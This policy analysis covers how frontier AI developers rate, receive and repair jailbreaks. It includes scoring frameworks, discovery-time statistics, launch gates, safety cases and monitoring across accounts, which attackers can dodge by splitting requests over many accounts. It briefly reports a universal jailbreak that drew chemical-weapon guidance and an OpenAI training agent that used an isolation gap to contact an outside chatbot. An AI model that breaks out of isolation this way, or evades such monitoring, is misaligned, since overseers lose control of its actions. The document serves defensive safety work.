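A jailbreak earns the top score of 4 for capability gain if misuse would have severe consequences and the output either matches a human expert's or would greatly speed up an expert's work. The score is lower if only some of the output works and an expert has to pick out the good parts. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. For discoverability, a public technique gets the highest score, while one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an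 intermediate score for techniques that a red team could find with ordinary effort.

Anthropic distinguishes a jailbreak's capability gain, which depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows about hacking, from its ease of weaponization, which depends on how skilled the user must be at prompting language models. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chat window may still produce output that a serious attacker doesn't need.

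The rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below, and Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". On a truly logarithmic scale, adding scores would amount to multiplying the quantities they stand for:

log(gain × breadth × ease × availability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

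This makes sense for risk, since a technique that is twice as useful and works on twice as many targets is roughly four times as dangerous. But a score of 0 doesn't cancel the other scores in a sum, as it would in a product. Without a special rule, a famous and effortless jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would still score points for being famous and effortless. Anthropic's rule is to stop scoring if capability gain is zero and rate the finding CJS-0.

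Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been severe, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would provide no capability gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The calculated level is a minimum, which Anthropic can raise if the calculation seems to understate the danger. It gives three possible reasons for doing so: a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no way to fix the weakness soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones. The first reason lets Anthropic give a high rating to a narrow or unreliable technique that produced one very dangerous output.

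### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. This framework also uses four scores. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes what earns the lowest and highest marks.

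| | Scores 0 | Scores 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Attacks about as well as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to run an automated attack |
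| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The final rating, from low to critical, combines severity and likelihood, and capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling on it. If a rater just added the four scores, a public jailbreak with no capability gain and top marks for everything else would get 9 out of 12. A narrow, hard-to-find jailbreak that unlocked the model's full hacking ability might get only 6 (3 + 1 + 1 + 1), although it is more dangerous. The ceiling limits the first jailbreak's rating, and the floor presumably keeps the second's from falling too low.

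Tom's Hardware gives the example of getting a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. An attacker can already buy this service on the black market, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless the model does the job better. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful. Developers should handle such jailbreaks through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

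The framework is not ready for use. Kumari reports that the Forum still plans to test it on different jailbreaks, and the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

### One finding on both scales

Suppose someone jailbreaks a guarded model into writing a working exploit for one flaw in one program. The jailbreak is a single message that succeeds on the second try, and it works for nothing else. The person who found it posts it online. Several weaker models will write the same exploit without a jailbreak.

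On Anthropic's scale, the rater scores the finding's capability gain as 0 and stops scoring, so it is rated CJS-0 even though it is public and easy to use.

On the Forum's scale, capability gain and scope are both 0, and ease of discovery is 3. Ease of deployment might be 2, because a novice could send the message but would still have to run the exploit. The scores total 5 out of 12, but the ceiling keeps the rating at the lowest level.

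Now suppose that no other model or tool can write this exploit, and everything else stays the same.

| | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Breadth or scope | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | High | About 2 |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | Full marks | 3 |
| Result | Above CJS-0 | 6 to 8 points out of 12 |

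On Anthropic's scale, the two scores for speed now count. If the flaw is critical and the program is widely used, Anthropic could raise the level further, even though the technique is narrow. On the Forum's scale, both the total and the ceiling rise. The prompt and the exploit are identical in both versions, so the ratings differ only because of what other models can do.

In an earlier description of the scale, which Resilient Cyber quotes, Anthropic gives a high weaponization score to a jailbreak that works on the first or second try. One success in two tries is too little evidence for that score, because it is consistent with almost any true success rate, from about 1% to about 99%. A rater should send the prompt another 20 or 30 times before scoring it. If it works on only 5% of those tries, the finder was lucky, and an attacker would need many retries, which lowers the score.

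### Where the scales differ

The largest difference is that Anthropic can raise a rating at its own discretion, while the Forum's framework limits how high a rating can go based on capability gain. Anthropic's approach handles unusual cases better, but two careful raters are more likely to reach different ratings with it.

Anthropic and the Forum also define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic compares the output with what a human expert can do. The Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, so its top score requires a jailbreak tax close to zero.

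A jailbreak gets the Forum's highest score for scope if it works for two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding software flaws and writing malware. This is less demanding than the word "universal" might suggest. FAR.AI's test instead required success on most requests in a subject.

Neither scale has a score for whether a technique works on other companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, describes an older formula that does include this:

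score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects + 0.30 × fidelity of the answers)

If the invented technique works against one of five companies and one of ten models, doesn't transfer to other subjects, and produces answers with 80% fidelity, it scores 3.05. If it works against all five companies and all ten models instead, it scores 6.4. 0DIN's formula has no term for capability gain, so the score is the same whether or not weaker models can write the exploit. 0DIN measures how widely a technique can be reproduced, while the two newer scales mostly measure whether reproducing it would matter. A developer deciding what to fix immediately needs one of the newer scales, and a researcher deciding which other companies to warn needs 0DIN's score.

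### Developers rating their own failures

Developers wrote both scales and will do most of the rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that companies mostly use unpublished criteria, so one developer might rate a finding as extremely serious while another is barely interested in it. Resilient Cyber compares developers rating their own jailbreaks to software vendors using their own vulnerability scoring systems, as some do.

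Publishing the criteria partly limits the rater's discretion, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale for that reason. Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level also helps. But the rater still has discretion, because deciding that capability gain is zero settles the result. Anthropic made that judgement itself about Amazon's report, by asking weaker models to do the same work.

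This score is the easiest to check independently. Testing whether other models can produce the same output requires the task and the output but not the jailbreak, so an outside body could run the comparison without seeing the dangerous part of the report. That wouldn't verify the other three scores, but it would catch the error that would be most convenient for a developer.

Resilient Cyber would rather have an independent organisation maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article acknowledges that its author is a founding member of that project. The argument for independence doesn't depend on choosing OWASP, though, and the Forum's framework doesn't answer it, because the Forum belongs to the companies whose models people are jailbreaking.

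### A baseline that moves

Both scales measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond what is already available elsewhere, so the same jailbreak will usually get a lower rating as other models improve. Falling ratings might look like progress in safety even while the models' jailbroken output was becoming more dangerous.

Rating a jailbreak by how much help it gives attackers beyond what they can get elsewhere is useful for deciding what to fix today, because blocking one source achieves little if the same help is available from another. But these ratings are a poor way to track risk over the years unless each one includes a date and the names of the models used for comparison.

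Whether other companies' guarded models belong in the baseline is harder to decide. Suppose three companies release equally capable models, and one technique jailbreaks all of them. If each company counts the other two models as available, each can rate its own finding at zero, even though an attacker with that technique has gained a great deal. Counting only what people can get without a jailbreak avoids this. But if one of the three companies has hardly any safeguards, the attacker has a real alternative, and the other two can fairly give their jailbreaks a low rating, so one developer's weak safeguards would make the others' failures look less serious.

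### When a low rating hides a first step

A rater can score only what the finder obtained, which may be much less than the technique can do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute first found a single-question jailbreak of Fable 5, then extended it within the week. A developer that had given the first version a low rating and not revisited it would have underestimated the jailbreak.

Anthropic's rule about combining jailbreaks partly addresses this problem by letting a weak finding receive a higher rating if it completes a stronger jailbreak. Anthropic does not say whether the rule applies to a finding whose scoring stopped at zero, and the rule only helps when someone has noticed the combination. The Forum's advice not to ignore a score of 0 is sensible, but a busy team will deal with critical reports first.

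A developer would do better to rate the technique after briefly trying to extend it. For a finding rated zero, the developer could try the same approach on a dozen harder targets, including some that only its own model can handle. If the approach fails on all of them, the low rating is much more believable. This takes a few hours per report, which is practical for reports from serious researchers but not for every screenshot on social media.

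Resilient Cyber objects that ratings also leave out where a model is running. The same jailbreak does far less damage in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS has the same gap. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS scores with a method based on more than theoretical severity. Resilient Cyber also cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Supporters of a shared scale can reply that each business should adjust the rating for its own systems. Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS.

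### Where researchers can send a jailbreak

A rating is useful only if the report reaches someone who can act on it. Anthropic has several routes, with very different terms.

People apply through HackerOne to join Anthropic's continuing bounty program, which includes weapons topics. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. Reported jailbreaks are easier to reproduce because the finder and the company are testing the same system. Participants sign an agreement not to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them.

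Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer its terms to those for weapons jailbreaks. Anyone can submit without signing an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that pressure after Fable 5's suspension led Anthropic to offer better terms for hacking, since weapons are no less dangerous.

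Before that programme opened, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its ordinary security bounty. It asked people who found one to report it by email instead, with enough detail for the company to replicate it.

OpenAI also runs a bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and applicants must again be accepted and sign an agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, under its terms "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). Neither company shows bounty participants the criteria it uses to grade their reports. When OpenAI opened its biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One said the work was in their area of interest but the agreement was "a lot to ask".

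Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either have no disclosure programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that they could flag an answer but not describe a technique, and they received no acknowledgement that anyone had read their feedback. They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience of retraining classifiers on reported attacks supports their argument.

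SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. By August 2026 he had received only an automated response. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to know.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this is why any particular report went unanswered, and understaffing would have the same effect. They find jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from the changes they propose, but their accounts of the terms are specific enough for others to check.

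### Confidentiality and a claim nobody can check

There is good reason to keep a working weapons jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, because anyone could use it once it was published. That reason doesn't justify a permanent ban on disclosure. Such a ban also hides how often safeguards fail, and it may keep a finder from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Developers can warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member companies have shared collections of jailbreaks under a confidential agreement. Companies outside the Forum would have to learn of these jailbreaks some other way, and the public can't tell how much the members share or how quickly.

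Confidentiality also affects the rating. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but gets the maximum score once somebody posts it. The lower score makes sense as long as nobody else finds the technique, but the confidentiality agreement binds only the person who signed it. If one skilled person found the technique in a week, another probably can.

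People who refuse to sign often publish on social media instead. On 24 July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed a universal jailbreak but withheld the technique. No developer or independent tester is known to have confirmed the claim. Withholding the technique was safer than posting it, but outsiders can't rate the jailbreak. It could be anything from informational to very serious, depending on which tasks it worked on, how often it failed and whether weaker models could have given the same answers.

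Waiting makes such a claim harder to check, because the developer may change its classifiers in the meantime. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text, would have proved that the prompt existed on the day of the claim, but not that it worked. To prove that it worked, Pliny would have to show the prompt to somebody both sides trusted, who could run it on the live model and publish only the result.

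### From report to fix

An attacker who already has a jailbreak can use it until the fix goes live. After someone else finds the same jailbreak, that leaves

time to report + time to read and reproduce + time to fix + time to deploy

If a company can retrain and deploy a classifier within days, as Anthropic says it can, but a jailbreak report waits two weeks in its inbox, the wait accounts for most of the delay. Handling reports sooner would then protect people more than retraining faster.

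Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept jailbreak reports year-round, on a wide range of dangers, and to publish its grading criteria. Confidentiality agreements would still cover the prompts and harmful answers, but people who find jailbreaks could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected companies immediately. An independent expert would hear appeals against a developer's rating. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics.

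In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive and rate jailbreak reports, notify every affected company at once and pay finders from a fund that developers support. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. No such figures exist today for comparing developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index of safety practices, even though only the first two run bounties for jailbreaks.

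The clearing house is modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though developers don't have to take part.

CERT/CC's usual way of pressuring slow vendors, the threat of publishing a flaw, may also work less well on AI developers. Once a flaw in ordinary software is public, users can often protect themselves by switching off the affected feature. The public can't protect itself from other people's use of a jailbreak, so publishing an unfixed one mainly helps attackers. A clearing house could still embarrass a slow company without revealing the technique by publishing the model's name, the severity rating and the number of days since the developer received the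 report.

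## What discovery times imply for testing before and after launch

A slow repair does much more harm if people find a new jailbreak every week than if they find one every year. Developers try to estimate the rate of discovery before launch by counting the hours red-teamers work and the jailbreaks they find. Simple arithmetic shows that even thousands of hours of red-teaming leave this estimate very uncertain.

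### A constant rate of discovery

Suppose that skilled people find universal jailbreaks of a system at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that success in one hour doesn't depend on what happened in any other. The chance of finding nothing in T hours is then

P(nothing in T hours) = e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from cutting the time into very short intervals, each with a tiny chance of success, and multiplying together the chances of failing in all of them.

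If 3,000 hours of red-teaming produce nothing, the true rate may be zero, or the testers may have been unlucky. To find the highest plausible rate, statisticians look for the one at which such bad luck would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−3,000r) = 0.05

3,000r = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours

The 3 doesn't depend on the length of the test, so the 95% upper bound after T clean hours is always about 3/T.

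Suppose the true rate is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, and the public spends another 3,700 hours attacking the system, as participants did in Anthropic's public demonstration. They would find 3.7 jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−3.7), or about 98%. A system can therefore go through 3,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak being found and still be almost certain to fail in the next 3,700.

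The 98% is a worst case because it uses the highest rate the test allows. A less pessimistic calculation assumes a single jailbreak in the combined 6,700 hours, with every hour equally likely to produce it. The chance that it turns up in the last 3,700 hours is then 3,700/6,700, or 55%. So a clean test followed by one public jailbreak is unsurprising even if the safeguards are as strong as before.

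A single early success is just as hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so six hours is the natural estimate of the average discovery time, m. But the experts may have been lucky or unlucky. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of m at which a search would last six hours or more only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−6/m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 1.6 hours

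The upper end is the value at which a search would succeed within six hours only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−6/m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 237 hours

The interval runs from less than an afternoon to about six weeks of full-time work. If the same experts kept searching and found ten separate jailbreaks in 60 hours, the average would still be six hours, but the interval would narrow to between 3.5 and 12.5 hours. A developer that wants to know how strong its classifier is should therefore ask testers to keep looking after their first success.

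### What a launch does to the number of hours

After launch, attackers can accumulate hours much faster than a red team can. Suppose 1,000 skilled people each spend two hours a day attacking a new model. They would spend 2,000 hours a day, or 14,000 in the first week, compared with 3,000 in the entire pre-launch test. The table shows what would happen at several true discovery rates.

| Average hours per jailbreak | Chance of a clean 3,000-hour test | Chance of a jailbreak in the first week | Chance of both |
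| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 5% | Over 99% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 37% | 99% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 75% | 56% |
| 30,000 | 90% | 37% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 13% | 13% |

If a jailbreak takes 10,000 hours to find on average, it is more likely than not that testers will find none and the public will then find one within a week. Both results would be accurate, although newspapers would probably report the jailbreak as a failure of testing.

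A developer can't realistically test for long enough before launch to show that a jailbreak in the first week is unlikely. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 10%, the developer would need about 400,000 hours of testing in which no one finds a jailbreak, which is 200 people working full-time for a year.

### Where the model fails

The calculation works only if testers and the public attack the same target. For example, the 5,000 hours of red-teaming on GPT-5 can't be used in the formula to predict the petrol bomb jailbreaks that followed its launch, because the total doesn't show how many hours testers spent on similar questions. SC Media also reports that GPT-5 did about as well as the older o3 and GPT-4o in OpenAI's own results on the StrongREJECT benchmark, so there was little reason to expect old techniques to stop working.

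A pre-launch test that finds no jailbreak is less reassuring if attackers differ in skill. Suppose one person in 100 can find a jailbreak, taking 50 hours on average, and nobody else can. A developer that recruits 100 people at random has a 37% chance of recruiting nobody who can find one, in which case giving the group more hours wouldn't help. If 10,000 people attack the model after launch, about 100 of them will be able to find a jailbreak, and one will probably do so in the first day or two.

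Testers' ideas also overlap. If half of the testers repeat what the other half have already tried, 3,000 hours of testing count as only 1,500, and the upper bound on the discovery rate doubles to one jailbreak per 500 hours. After launch, sharing ideas speeds up the search, because one person can post a partial success and another can finish it.

People get better at attacking a particular classifier as they learn how it responds, so their later hours are more productive than their first. In Anthropic's demonstration, nobody got all eight answers in less than 33 hours. Active participants in the earlier bounty averaged about 26 hours each if they spent 4,720 hours in total, which is Anthropic's best estimate, or about 16 if they spent 3,000. The classifiers and rules differed, but many participants in the bounty may have stopped before they learned enough to succeed. If so, 3,000 hours from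 20 persistent people would be a better test than the same number from 180 people who gave up early.

When a developer changes a classifier, it is unclear how many of the earlier testing hours still count. Spread over two months, 3,000 hours come to 50 a day. If the developer retrains the classifier every day and counts only the hours spent on the current version, the upper bound is one jailbreak per 17 hours. Counting so few hours is too strict because successive versions resemble each other, but counting all 3,000 is too generous because any retraining might have introduced a new weakness.

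A model based on skilled hours doesn't account for automated search. OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours on automated search against GPT-5.6, and there is no agreed way to convert those into expert hours. The Institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks of their own. OpenAI says it will keep its automated red-teaming running throughout deployment. Attackers can also automate their searches, in which case money and account bans limit them more than skilled time does.

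Attackers also adapt, which makes jailbreaks much harder to forecast than ordinary failures. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply, and counted how often the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI checked this method by using GPT-5.5 to simulate itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2. The method works because most people ask a new model much the same things as they asked the old one, but attackers change their messages when the old ones stop working.

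Most of these problems make a test that finds no jailbreaks look more reassuring than it should. The main exception is that developers often tell testers things about the safeguards that attackers don't know, which makes each hour of testing more productive.

### A launch gate or a fast repair

One response is to refuse to launch until the safeguards pass. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, takes this approach. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High level of capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, this requirement also applies during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

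Everyone who decides whether to launch a model works for OpenAI or sits on its board. A stricter process would have someone outside the company test the safeguards and confirm that repairs work before launch. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, technology companies have called for independent assessment but still do much of the testing internally.

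An independent test of GPT-5.5 found a universal jailbreak, but OpenAI launched the model before the UK AI Security Institute could check the final safeguards. If a confirmed repair had been required before launch, OpenAI would have had to give the Institute a correctly configured version and wait for the result. This should usually take days for a jailbreak that testers have already written down.

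A rule that allowed a launch only if testers found no jailbreaks would be a bad one. By December 2025, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so developers facing such a rule could launch nothing, look for less capable testers, or shorten the test. Shortening it would help because a system can get through 100 hours without a jailbreak much more easily than 3,000. A workable rule would set the testers' hours and access in advance and base the launch decision on how much effort their jailbreaks took.

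The alternative is to assume that people will find jailbreaks and to limit how long each one works. Neilon (2024) argues in *From Crisis to Control* that tests before launch may greatly underestimate what a model can do, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of it. He describes a plan by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A company following it would decide in advance which events should trigger a response and who would handle them, watch for those events after launch, act when one occurred, and review what happened.

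Anthropic relies partly on this approach. It wants its own staff and partners to find major jailbreaks before malicious users do, and is creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. To be first, defenders need to do most of the searching. If defenders spend D hours a week on it, attackers spend A hours, and everyone is equally skilled, the chance that defenders find the next jailbreak first is

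D / (D + A)

To find a jailbreak first nine times out of ten, defenders need to spend nine times as many hours searching as attackers do. That is hard for a popular model, although better access and automated search make defenders' hours more productive.

Repair time matters as much as the discovery rate. If people publish new jailbreaks at an average rate of a per day, and each works for d days before the developer fixes it, the share of time when at least one works is

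1 − e^(−ad)

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most about one day in every five to ten. If each repair took three days, this would allow one new public jailbreak every two to four weeks. Halving the repair time to a day and a half would allow twice as many.

Stopping an incident can take longer than detecting it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Nobody had jailbroken the agent, and a public product may need a different response.

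Staged release delays jailbreaks but doesn't strengthen the safeguards. In the example with one jailbreak per 10,000 hours of attack, attackers who spend 2,000 hours a day would find the first jailbreak after five days on average. If the developer first releases the model only to trusted partners, who attack it 1% as much, the average wait is 500 days. A two-week preview like GPT-5.6's is therefore a weak test of how well the safeguards will resist public attacks, unless the developer also pays people to attack them. The preview still limits who could misuse the model while testing continues.

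Whether developers can rely on repairs after launch instead of testing beforehand depends mostly on whether the repairs would come in time. A developer can't take back an answer that someone has already saved. If one answer could cause serious damage, such as a working exploit for a flaw in widely used software, a repair three days later may be useless. The same repair would hinder someone who needs months of guidance much more. Developers therefore need both tests before launch and repairs after it, but they have little excuse for waiting until after launch to retest a known jailbreak.

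### From hours to expected harm

A developer that tests its classifiers before launch and fixes jailbreaks afterward still has to decide how many hours of resistance are enough. Clymer and colleagues approach this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Their hypothetical developer has to show that the guarded AI assistant doesn't raise expected large-scale harm above a threshold, T. The developer could measure this harm in deaths or financial damage per year.

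The calculation compares the world without the assistant to the world with it. For each, the developer estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after working on a harmful project for a given time, and how long novices will keep trying. The developer first makes the estimate for an assistant without safeguards, then adds the time red-teamers needed to get forbidden answers.

As a simplified example, suppose that 100 people start such a project each year, and that the share still trying after t months is e^(−t/3). Assume the project takes 24 months without the assistant and six with it, and that a novice needs 60 hours to find a jailbreak, ten times as long as the Institute's experts took for GPT-5.5.

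| Situation | Time needed | People who finish, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 24 months | 0.03 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6 months | 13.5 |
| Safeguards, with a jailbreak that keeps working | About 6.3 months | 12 |
| Safeguards, with each jailbreak fixed after two weeks of use | About 10.5 months | 3 |

Judging safeguards by the first discovery time alone is misleading, because it leaves out how long a jailbreak keeps working. In an invented example, a jailbreak takes 60 hours to find, which hardly matters to someone who can then use it for six months. If the developer instead fixes each jailbreak after two weeks of use, people have to find 13 of them, and three quarters of those who would otherwise have finished give up, even though the classifier is equally hard to get past. The example assumes that people need the assistant throughout and can't copy or buy a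 jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues connect response time to harm through three policies. The developer doesn't launch a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold T. After launch, the red team keeps searching and the developer keeps updating the estimate. If the estimate is rising towards T, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access before the estimate reaches it.

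The estimate therefore has to cover the time the developer would need to respond. The paper uses one month, which it calls an arbitrary stand-in, and requires the developer to allow for the safeguards suddenly failing completely during that time. In the example, an unguarded assistant leads to 13.5 finished projects a year, or about 1.1 a month. If the developer could respond in three days, the figure would be about 0.1 over those three days.

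The weakest part of the method is the estimate of how long people are willing to keep trying, since it has to come largely from expert judgement. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that risk-based thresholds measure the right thing directly but are hard to apply reliably. For hacking, most companies instead use capability thresholds, such as whether a model can carry out an attack without human help. Companies can use these to decide when they need safeguards, but not to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

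The safety case also covers only novices. Even 1,000 hours of searching might not deter a well-funded team. The Frontier Model Forum finds the same gap in companies' policies, which generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

Clymer and colleagues follow five steps from the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards. The developer first specifies which attackers and which harm the safeguards must address. It then describes the safeguards, tests them in the third and fourth steps, and uses the evidence to argue that they are sufficient. Specifying the requirement first matters because a developer that has already seen its results can choose a standard that it meets. The Institute also warns that safeguards may become less effective after launch as the number of attackers grows, so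 a safety case written for launch day needs updating.

### What developers promise and what governments ask

OpenAI now says it writes safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. 日本時事新聞 reports that, for external release, OpenAI runs automated attacks on its most advanced models and has third parties test the most capable ones.

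GPT-5.5 had third-party testing, so that alone would not have changed what happened. The value of this promise depends on whether OpenAI will wait for testers to confirm its fixes, and on what the testers can publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that results from red-teaming before launch were confidential or needed its approval, and that it had the final say over what appeared in its system cards.

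Some newer agreements are more open. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announces that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can access source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

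These assessments won't show how long a public classifier withstands attacks by outsiders, because the first ones cover models during training and internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors are there for short pilots, can't read the company's Slack messages, and can talk to only some of its staff. He still welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

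Anthropic made its main promises to the US government when it brought back Fable 5. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and technical staff to help them. After launch, it promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for officials to test. These promises come close to holding a launch until a fix is confirmed, but Anthropic doesn't say how early officials would get access or whether a jailbreak they found would delay a launch.

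The US executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a clearinghouse where government agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities together, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Jailbreaks need different repairs from ordinary software flaws, so reporting software flaws wouldn't necessarily get jailbreaks fixed. Anthropic promises to report jailbreaks separately. It also proposes a voluntary testing standard for the industry and calls for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier model developers.

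Companies can use the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models should assess severe risks before release, keep monitoring them afterwards and report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices match the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

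OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while its Preparedness Framework does not. According to the Frontier Model Forum, computing power is the easiest threshold to measure, but a model that took more of it to train isn't always more dangerous. Using it to decide who must assess their models is reasonable, because a law needs a threshold that companies can't easily dispute. Computing power is still a poor guide to how many hours a model's classifiers should withstand attack, because that depends on what a jailbreak would let an attacker do.

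### Monitoring across requests and accounts

A system that examines failed jailbreak attempts together can usually detect the search for a jailbreak before one gets past the input classifier or soon after, even though the classifier itself classifies the successful prompt as harmless.

The classifier in the earlier example blocks 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. If the developer reviews any account with at least five blocks in its last 20 requests, an attacker who tries 20 disguises for the same forbidden question will almost certainly be flagged for review. An ordinary user has less than one chance in ten billion of reaching five blocks in any given 20 requests, if wrong blocks are independent. Counting blocks therefore separates attackers from ordinary users far better than any single classifier decision.

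Combining requests also helps when the classifier blocks none of them. Suppose someone splits a dangerous project into small questions, each only twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Under the usual rule for combining independent evidence, after n such questions

odds of an attacker = starting odds × 2^n

If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, ten questions raise the probability that a given account does to about 1%, so about 99 out of 100 accounts flagged at that point would be innocent. Twenty questions raise it to about 91%, even though no single question would justify a block.

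OpenAI uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across GPT-5.6 conversations that no single moment would make clear. After release, according to 日本時事新聞, AI agents and human reviewers also investigate users suspected of misuse, and can combine information from several accounts. Combining it matters because an attacker can open 20 accounts and send a differently disguised request from each. Each account then has at most one block, which looks like a classifier's mistake unless somebody notices that the messages are similar or that the accounts share a payment card.

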